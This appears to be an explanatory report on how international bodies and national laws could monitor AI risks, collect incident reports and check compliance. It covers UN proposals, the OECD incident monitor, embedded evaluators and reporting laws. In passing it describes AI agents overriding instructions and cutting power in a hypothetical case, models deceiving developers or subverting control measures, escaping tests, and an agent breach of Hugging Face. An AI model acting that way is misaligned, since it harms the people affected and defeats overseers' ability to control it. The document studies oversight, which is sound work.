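# Monitoring, incident reporting and compliance in international AI governance, and why intergovernmental bodies are rarely given these tasks

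## The three functions and the UN proposal to create them

International AI governance consists of the agreements, standards and organisations through which governments try to manage AI, which a few companies in a few countries build and people nearly everywhere use. Much of it so far is principles and declarations. An international body that went further would have three main tasks: watching the technology for emerging dangers (monitoring), learning of harmful events when they happen (incident reporting), and deciding whether governments and companies have kept the rules they accepted (compliance). Governments already let international inspectors do similar work for nuclear material and chemical weapons. A UN advisory group described in 2023 what such a body might do for AI, but in 2024 it declined to recommend creating one.

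### What an intergovernmental body can and cannot do

An intergovernmental body is an organisation whose members are states and whose powers are those its members grant. Examples include the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Such a body's mandate is the text that sets out what it may and must do. At the UN, a mandate can be in the founding Charter or in a resolution or decision of one of the organs where states meet. UN staff carry out mandates but cannot write their own. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025) by describing mandates as "the property and responsibility of Member States". In June 2023, he said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA but added, as Global News reported, that "only member states can create it".

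A mandate does not guarantee a budget, either. According to the United Nations, more than 15 per cent of General Assembly resolutions in 2024 ordered new activities "within existing resources", and such resolutions are over four times as common as in 2000. States could easily give a UN office the job of tracking AI accidents without funding any staff to do it.

A mandate's legal force also depends on the kind of text that contains it. Under Article 10 of the Charter, which the United Nations University's *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024) quotes, the General Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to member states. An Assembly resolution can therefore set up a panel, a forum or an office inside the UN, but it cannot oblige a government to report an accident or to let inspectors into a data centre. Such obligations usually come from a treaty, which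 binds only the states that consent to it. The IAEA's inspections, for example, rest on legally binding agreements between states and the agency, as the United Nations (2024) noted in a white paper on AI governance.

The Security Council is the one large exception. *Binding or Not?* (2024), a law-journal article on the Council's resolutions, explains that Article 25 of the UN Charter makes the Council's decisions binding on UN members. But each of the five permanent members can veto them, and two of those members, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers. The Council therefore seems unlikely to impose AI inspections on either country.

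None of these texts normally binds a company directly. States accept the obligation, write it into their own law, and have a national regulator apply it. Civil aviation shows that this can work well. The member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) vote on safety standards. Airlines may comment but have no vote, and ICAO cannot punish anyone. The United Nations explained that the standards still matter because states put them into national aviation law, and because a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar another country's flights from its airspace if that country falls short. An international rule for AI developers would have to work the same way. If a government signed the rule but passed no law, the international body could complain about the state but could not enforce the rule against the developer.

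### What each function needs

Monitoring is the continuing collection and analysis of information about AI capabilities, risks and harms, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm (laws differ on how serious the harm must be). Incident reporting is the duty or practice of telling an authority about an incident, and the company involved usually makes the report. The compliance function is to decide whether an actor has met its obligations and to start a response if it has not. It depends on verification, which means independently checking whether a state's or company's declarations are true and complete.

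A hypothetical case shows how the demands on an international body grow from one function to the next. Suppose a company in country A sells an AI agent that runs electricity networks, and a network operator in country B installs it. A body that only did monitoring might notice, from published test results and academic papers, that agents of this type increasingly override their instructions to save time. It would need good analysts to do this. Companies' unpublished test results would help a great deal, but without them the body could still publish a useful warning, which nobody would have to act on.

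Then the agent disconnects three substations and a city loses power for a day. The operator and the company hold the logs that would show why, and both have reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of lawsuits. Incident reporting therefore needs a law in A, B or both that requires them to disclose what happened. If the same agent runs networks in forty other countries, incident reporting also needs a way for one government to warn the others. Even then, whoever receives the report relies largely on the company's account.

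Suppose that A and B had both signed a treaty requiring each government to make sure that such agents pass a safety test before sale, and B alleges that A let this one through untested. An international body with the compliance function would have to see A's regulatory files and the company's test records, including the disputed parts that A would rather withhold, and perhaps examine the model itself. It would have to judge whether the records were genuine and tell a sovereign government that it had violated the treaty. Unless some consequence followed, the finding would have about as much effect as the original warning.

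As a rough guide, monitoring can begin with public information and no authority over anyone. Incident reporting needs private information about particular events and the power to demand it. Compliance needs access against the inspected party's wishes and the power to judge whether it has complied. This order is not strict, since a body monitoring unreleased models inside companies would need more access than one that only received reports of power cuts.

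### The Advisory Body's seven functions

Modern discussion of giving these tasks to an international organisation starts largely from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which Guterres convened in October 2023. The body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from government, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity, so their conclusions committed no state. Their terms of reference expressly allowed them to recommend the functions, form and timelines of "a new international agency".

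Two months later, the UN AI Advisory Body published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023). The body had reviewed what existing organisations do, including the IAEA, ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It had also looked for gaps in nine current AI initiatives, including the EU's AI Act and China's interim measures on AI services. The report listed seven functions that an institution or network of institutions should perform, and arranged them in a figure by "institutional hardness", but it did not propose an institution to perform them.

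The group did not define that phrase. The law professor David Kaye noticed the omission in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024) and took the scale to run from soft law to hard law, with assessment at the soft end and compliance at the hard end. That reading fits the list. Function 1 is scientific assessment and horizon scanning. Functions 2 to 5 cover making national rules compatible, harmonising standards, easing the use of AI across borders, and sharing data, talent and compute (the processing power that AI needs). The two hardest functions include monitoring, incident reporting and compliance.

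Function 6 is to "monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response". The UN AI Advisory Body justified it by listing dangers that cross borders: easier access to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, bots that damage markets by spreading harmful information, and "rogue AI escaping control", which it would not rule out. It suggested two models. One was a "techno-prudential" framework, analogous to the macro-prudential rules that central banks use to keep the whole financial system resilient. The other was the reporting that states already do through the IAEA on nuclear safety and through the World Health Organization on disease outbreaks.

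Function 7, "compliance and accountability based on norms", was worded more tentatively. Accountability here means the consequences an actor faces after a finding against it. The group said it could not rule out that the world would need binding rules and enforcement, but its concrete suggestions were milder. States might report on their own conduct, as they do in the Universal Periodic Review, the UN process in which governments examine one another's human rights records. Global forums might also help settle disputes, as the World Trade Organization does.

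A table then broke the work into 15 subfunctions and gave each a "possible timeframe" for setting it up.

| Possible time needed | Subfunctions |
|---|---|
| 6–12 months | Scientific assessment; horizon scanning; risk classification; inclusive participation; convening and international learning; international coordination |
| 12–24 months | Access to benefits; capacity building; joint research and development; policy harmonisation; standard setting |
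| 24–36 months | Norm elaboration (negotiating binding and non-binding rules) |
| More than 36 months | Enforcement; stabilisation and response; monitoring and verification |

Counting from publication, the fastest group could have been running by the end of 2024 and the slowest not before the end of 2026. The sequence makes sense because nobody can verify compliance with rules that haven't been written. The slowest group is also by far the most intrusive. For instance, under "stabilisation and response", the UN AI Advisory Body imagined states jointly maintaining an emergency capacity that included "off-switches".

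The timetable supports the claim that checking and enforcing would take longest, but it is less informative about monitoring and gives almost no guidance on how long a plain reporting system would take. Horizon scanning and risk classification, which are both monitoring in the sense defined above, are among the quickest items. The "monitoring" in the slowest group is oversight of whether AI systems comply with international law, which is much closer to verification. Incident reporting has no row of its own. The closest entry is a mention of "information sharing mechanisms" in the row for enforcement, next to dispute resolution and liability. Function 6 is also labelled "reporting and peer review" in the figure, which differs from its name in the text.

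### The final report

The group then received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 expert sessions with over 500 participants. Some respondents wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". But *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN AI Advisory Body's final report, states in paragraph 181 that the case for an agency that could monitor AI, demand reports, verify compliance and enforce rules "has not been made thus far", and that member states had not shown much appetite for "an expensive new organization". Paragraph 50 adds a legal argument, which the group attributed to the feedback it received, that treaty obligations would have to come before institutions to monitor and enforce them.

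These reasons are stronger for some of the three functions than for others. The argument about treaties is strong for compliance, because there can be no breach without an obligation. It is weaker for monitoring, as the UN AI Advisory Body in effect conceded by recommending an international scientific panel to survey AI's capabilities and risks, which needed no treaty. Even for compliance, the body itself pointed to exceptions, the Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force, which manage financial risks "without recourse to treaties". Governments' lack of appetite in 2024 also might not last.

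The group's statement that nobody had made the case is the hardest to assess. Its terms of reference had invited it to work on an agency, and it reported that this "became clear" in consultations, without setting out the arguments on each side. Seven months earlier, Kaye had wondered whether the final report would follow its insights through or "hesitate in the face of undoubted resistance" from the most powerful players. It may be that nobody had made the case, or the group may have hesitated because of such resistance. The group also said that it had considered what was realistic within a year.

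The report recommended lighter measures: the panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments and other participants, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, and four measures on standards, training, funding and data. From Function 6, it kept incident reporting as one item on the dialogue's agenda. Under Recommendation 2, participants would "share voluntarily significant AI incidents that stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies". The one-day power cut in the invented example would probably not qualify if country B's own agencies had coped. Because sharing would be voluntary, a government could also choose not to report an incident that did qualify. A forum that meets twice a year can help states learn from an accident, but it is no use for warning them while the accident is still happening.

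The UN AI Advisory Body did not treat the matter as closed. If risks became more serious and more concentrated, it wrote, states might need a stronger institution after all, and paragraph 207 offers possible thresholds for beginning that move:

- the prospect that someone will develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a human, a company or a state
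- signs that AI systems have qualities suggesting the emergence of "superintelligence", which the group said no system of 2024 had

This is circular, because evidence that a system may be uncontrollable is likely to appear first inside the company developing it, and an outside body with no right to look there would depend on the company to disclose it. The group partly recognized this problem. It warned that, given the speed and opacity of AI systems, "waiting for a threat to emerge" may mean that any response comes too late, and it proposed that experts keep watch in the meantime. But it did not say who would declare that a threshold had been crossed, and it left any decision to begin a formal process to member states.

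Under paragraph 209, the agency might then develop safety standards, monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights, and promote peaceful uses of AI. It could also receive and investigate reports of incidents or misuse, verify compliance with international obligations, and coordinate accountability, emergency responses and remedies for harm. This goes well beyond the voluntary sharing in Recommendation 2, because the agency could check a company's account of an incident for itself and dispute a government's claim that it is complying.

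The list does not specify what information the agency would need, who would have to supply it, or what would happen if they refused. Working out these details is the first step in judging whether the Advisory Body stopped short because the functions would not work for AI, or because states did not want to grant the powers that would make them work.

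## How an international body could monitor AI risks

A lot of information about AI is public or available to people a developer lets in. An international body could collect press reports of harm, review the scientific literature, read companies' reports about themselves, use the results of government tests, or rely on outside evaluators who work inside the companies. It would need nobody's permission to use press reports, but these only cover harm that journalists have noticed. Outside evaluators can study models the public has never used, but only on terms the company accepts.

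### Press reports

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database compiled from news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD takes the events that Event Registry tags with AI-related concepts, which number about 1,000 a day.

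Language models sort the events. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model, discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then labels the rest as incidents (AI led to actual harm), hazards (AI could plausibly have led to harm, including near misses) or unrelated. The models repeat this process on the text of the individual articles, and if most articles about an event receive a different label, the event is given that label instead. Another model uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write a summary and fill in details such as the country and the severity of the harm. The last step is to merge entries that describe the same event.

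The OECD runs this process daily on events from one to four days earlier, which is fast for an international organisation. It gives two different averages for the number of incidents and hazards identified each day, around 10 and around 30, without explaining the difference. These amount to about 3,650 and 11,000 entries a year. Both are small fractions of the events processed, so even a low error rate matters a lot. If the models wrongly accepted one unrelated event in a hundred, they would add about ten false entries a day. The second check, on the articles themselves, should remove some of these, but nobody at the OECD independently verifies the stories.

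Missing events are probably a bigger problem than false ones. In the hypothetical power cut, newspapers would report that a city had lost electricity. But if the network operator kept quiet about the AI agent, Event Registry would not tag the story with an AI concept, and the story would never reach the OECD's models. A model that misbehaves inside a company's own test environment makes no news unless somebody discloses it. The OECD accepts that its entries are likely only a subset of all incidents. It plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and direct submissions that follow its common reporting framework.

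Trends in the data are also hard to interpret. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the entries into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent. A theme's share can fall while the harm grows. Suppose that all coverage was about either privacy or faked videos, and that reports about privacy rose from 100 to 120 while reports about faked videos rose from 100 to 300. Privacy's share would drop from 50 per cent to 29 per cent, although the number of reports about it had risen. Even the number of reports depends on editors' interest as well as on harm. An international body could use this data to find cases worth investigating, but not to estimate how common a type of harm is.

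### Scientific assessment

Expert panels can cover risks that have not yet harmed anyone. Two international panels now exist, both led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The older project is the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 experts led by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks are emerging and how well safety measures work. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

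The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Advisory Body had recommended, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Inquirer reported that, according to Guterres, they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies. The United States complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen them. The Panel's remit is wider than the Safety Report's because it includes AI's benefits and its effects on economies, culture and human rights, but it excludes military AI, where governments are most secretive.

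The United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that set up the Panel, gives it the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The Panel must give the UN one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and it may also write thematic briefs. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* adds that the Panel will give updates on its work up to twice a year.

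The Panel cannot compel anyone to give it evidence, because the Assembly resolution that created it does not bind states or companies. It can ask developers for unpublished results, and some may agree, but in practice it relies on what researchers and companies have published and what its members learn through their own contacts.

This matters more for some risks than for others. Economists can study AI's effects on jobs from public statistics, but the best evidence on whether a new model deceives its developers is in training records, which the developer owns. The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. In announcing it, the United Nations (2026) said that governments need evidence to make good decisions, but that conclusive evidence may arrive only when it is too late for action to help. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that science could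 not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. That warning is useful and required no special access, but the Panel would find it much harder to produce a warning about a particular model.

The Panel is also limited by its speed. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and a yearly review will always be behind a field that changes in months. Thematic briefs help, but the first came out two months after the incident it covered, which is quick for a scientific body but too slow to serve as an alarm. According to UN News' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), it appeared on 21 September and dealt with the breach of the online platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, which had ended in July.

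### Company reports and government tests

Companies know the most about their own models, so the easiest way to learn more is to ask them. In 2023, the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima Process. The OECD collects and publishes companies' answers to standard questions about how they follow the code. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a February 2026 session at which the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said that 25 organisations in nine countries had filed reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the early filers.

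The filings mostly describe a company's procedures for identifying and managing risks, securing its systems and dealing with incidents. A company can truthfully report that it has a process for handling incidents without disclosing how many it handled last year or what went wrong. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not audit the answers. The total of 25 also does not show how well the scheme covers the most capable general-purpose models, because a small software firm counts the same as OpenAI. Still, standard questions make companies easier to compare, and others can cite a written answer against a company if the answer turns out to be false.

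Government testers can check some of this themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are among several national institutes that test advanced models. In a survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes, and with private laboratories, to test its o3 model. These testers received early versions as well as launch candidates. OpenAI said it reported on their findings "where possible and relevant", so it had a large say in what the public learned.

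The institutes coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The network compares testing methods, which matters because two institutes that test the same model differently may reach different conclusions about how dangerous it is. But it has no authority to require developers to submit models or members to share their results with each other. Most countries have no institute and depend on what other countries' institutes publish.

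The EU is a partial exception. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU and to evaluate those models itself. The Commission's AI Office does this work with technical assistance from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A group of states can therefore give a common institution the power to demand information. But the EU's members had already given it far more authority than any government has offered a UN body, and most frontier developers are based outside the EU.

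### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model for a few weeks reveals little about how its developer trained it or how it behaves when used inside the company. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises with internal data.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, but evaluators would see this material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*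 (2026) reported that the team had six people.

METR had by then been studying for two months whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This is important to monitor because a developer whose models improve their successors could advance faster than governments can react. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR held about fifteen interviews and received no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR also saw internal benchmark scores and data on computing power, headcount and AI use.

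METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, that figure fell to 1.4. This may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', as Bot Mutiny reported. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

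Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still explain the apparent acceleration as a single jump, with no lasting increase in pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models ruled out this explanation. If so, a scientific panel working from published results in autumn 2026 could have made a reasonable but mistaken case that little had changed.

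But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and could reveal whether they depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

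The arrangement did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version would have found it difficult to argue this second point.

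OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four assessors and gave each a limited subject:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the measures meant to control them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.
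- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses internally to detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought that this looked a lot like contract work.

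Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics said the programme fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen these relationships.

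Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the embedded staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask for redactions of non-public information, although Transluce can publicly report if these affected its conclusions. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. This is a serious gap for monitoring because a company's most capable systems are often unreleased. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may act on them, but no government will receive them under the terms that Transluce describes.

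Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison with bank supervisors. Gyges argued that METR had too few staff, that some of them had, by METR's own account, strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. METR's later criticism of the August risk report suggests that those ties have not silenced it. Eleven weeks with fewer than three full-time staff does seem too little for a company of Anthropic's importance. More money could fix that, but not the lack of authority. Anthropic or OpenAI could end an evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor. An evaluator that knows this might soften its conclusions without being asked.

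METR has also tried a version that covers several companies at once, which is closer to what an international body would need. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a new model.

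### How the five sources compare

| Source | Coverage | Timeliness | Independence from developers | Power to demand information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports | Public harm in many countries; little from inside companies | One to four days | High | None |
| Scientific assessment | Broad, but mostly published evidence | Yearly, with briefs in between | High | None |
| Company self-reports | 25 organisations in February 2026; mostly procedures | When the company files | None | None |
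| National institutes | Models that developers share | Often before release | Fairly high, but each answers to its own government | Usually none; the EU has legal powers |
| Embedded evaluators | A few questions at a few companies, including unreleased models | During training or internal use; publication comes later | Mixed, since the company controls access and redactions | None |

An international body could combine these sources to fill some of the gaps. A cluster of press reports about one type of agent, for instance, could prompt the Scientific Panel to write a brief and national institutes to test similar products. The body could do this soon, with a modest staff and no new law. Its monitoring would still be weakest for unreleased models, which only evaluators invited by the developers can examine closely.

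Better disclosure terms might help there without giving the body power to compel access. Anthropic says it made the redactions because competitors could use the information. That is a reason not to publish it, but a weaker reason to withhold it from an official reader who can keep it confidential. Transluce's arrangement already separates a public report from a complete one, and companies could agree to send the complete one to an international body as well as to their own boards. They would probably object that such a body answers to many governments, some of which would want to pass the contents to their own AI industries. This worry is reasonable, and it would grow with the value of the information.

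National authorities can legally compel companies in their jurisdiction to hand over documents, which an international body cannot do. After METR's assessment appeared, Mowshowitz urged the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested. The UN's Scientific Panel would have to request the report from Anthropic or ask the US government to demand it.

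## How an AI incident becomes a report

A reporting law requires a company to come forward without being asked when a defined kind of event occurs, whereas a subpoena is useful only to officials who already suspect something. The EU, California and New York have passed such reporting laws for advanced AI, and China has narrower ones. For any of them to work, someone has to notice the event, decide that it meets the legal definition and file a report in time. Investigators then have to find out why it happened, and other companies have to hear what the investigators found.

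*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It identifies seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make.

| Choice | Options | Steps it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | All |
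| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Detection, filing |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Classification |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss or harm | Classification |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Filing |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Filing |
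| Action after the report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Investigation, sharing of lessons |

A reporting system's policy goal shapes most of its other features. People admit mistakes more readily when nobody will punish them, so a system for learning is often voluntary and run by an agency that cannot issue fines, while a system for accountability is usually mandatory and run by a regulator. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, and suggested that governments might need a separate system for each.

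### Detection

In the hypothetical power cut, the network operator and the seller of the AI agent hold the logs, but the developer of the underlying model may not notice anything. If only the developer had a duty to report, the event would go unreported unless the operator or the seller volunteered the information.

Members of the public rarely report problems directly to the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 per cent of consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and only 10 per cent told a public agency. Aviation addresses this by collecting reports from many sources. Airlines and others report an estimated 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States. Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic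 staff supply 7 per cent of all the reports and add details to another 7 per cent.

Sometimes only the developer can see the danger. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give the example of a model that helps someone with a weapon. The developer can read the conversation but cannot see what the person does next. Anyone who later sees the harm may not know that AI was involved. If a law requires a report only after harm, the developer therefore has to judge something it cannot observe, and it is also the party with the least reason to volunteer the information.

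### Classification

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

American states set a much higher bar. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four categories require actual harm:

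- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage

The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring. Harm is not required, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

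The European definition is broad but hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer would have to list every EU obligation that protects fundamental rights, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would appear in its own data. The American thresholds are easier to test but exclude many incidents. Companies have exploited both weaknesses in other industries. When the US road safety regulator was vague about which documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. When state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data, companies did not report cases in which the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.

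Arnold and Llerena also criticize the American test for requiring answers too early. A report is supposed to start an investigation, but often only an investigation can show whether a model deceived its developer or whether the event points to a wider danger.

Neither approach captures many near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. If AI incidents are similar, a law limited to serious harm will miss most of the events developers could learn from. But a regulator could not read a report on every odd chatbot output, so a near-miss rule still needs a threshold. It could, for instance, cover any case in which a model gained access to a system its developer had tried to block it from using.

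### Filing

The EU AI Act imposes two reporting duties. *Article 73* (2024) covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) summarises China's rules, which date from 2023.

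| Rule | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | The Act's four outcomes | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Authority of the country where it happened; for some systems, the EU's AI Office | No | No |
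| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same outcomes, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only as background to a reportable incident | Unclear |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | The four categories of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, police or another safety authority | Only some deception by a model | Yes, but with the same thresholds |
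| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | As in California | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California |
| China, 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers of services to the public | Illegal content or misuse | "Promptly" | Competent authorities | Illegal content counts without proof of harm | No |

These deadlines are hard to compare because they start running at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, while the Code's periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the event. A short deadline does little to speed up reporting if a company can delay reaching the conclusion that starts it.

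The rules are also at different stages. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. The EU's duty for general-purpose models dates from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

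Article 73 has also applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers almost nothing so far because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by December 2027 will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early, and some widely used systems may stay outside the reporting rules for years.

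Penalties also differ. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report under Article 73 at €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, 3 per cent would be $300 million, while $1 million would be 0.01 per cent of revenue.

### Investigation and lessons

A report can be filed on time and still contain little information. Arnold and Llerena write that the American state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. They list what officials would want to know after a model escaped a test: how secure the test environment was, what instructions the model had, how long the company took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before.

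The EU asks for more. Under Article 73, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. Signatories of the Code must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. But the company still investigates itself. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that the EU requires neither an independent external investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. It recommends both, along with rules on which data developers must preserve.

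In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents but cannot regulate or punish airlines. Wei and Heim credit this separation with making companies more willing to take part. None of the AI laws in the table creates an equivalent.

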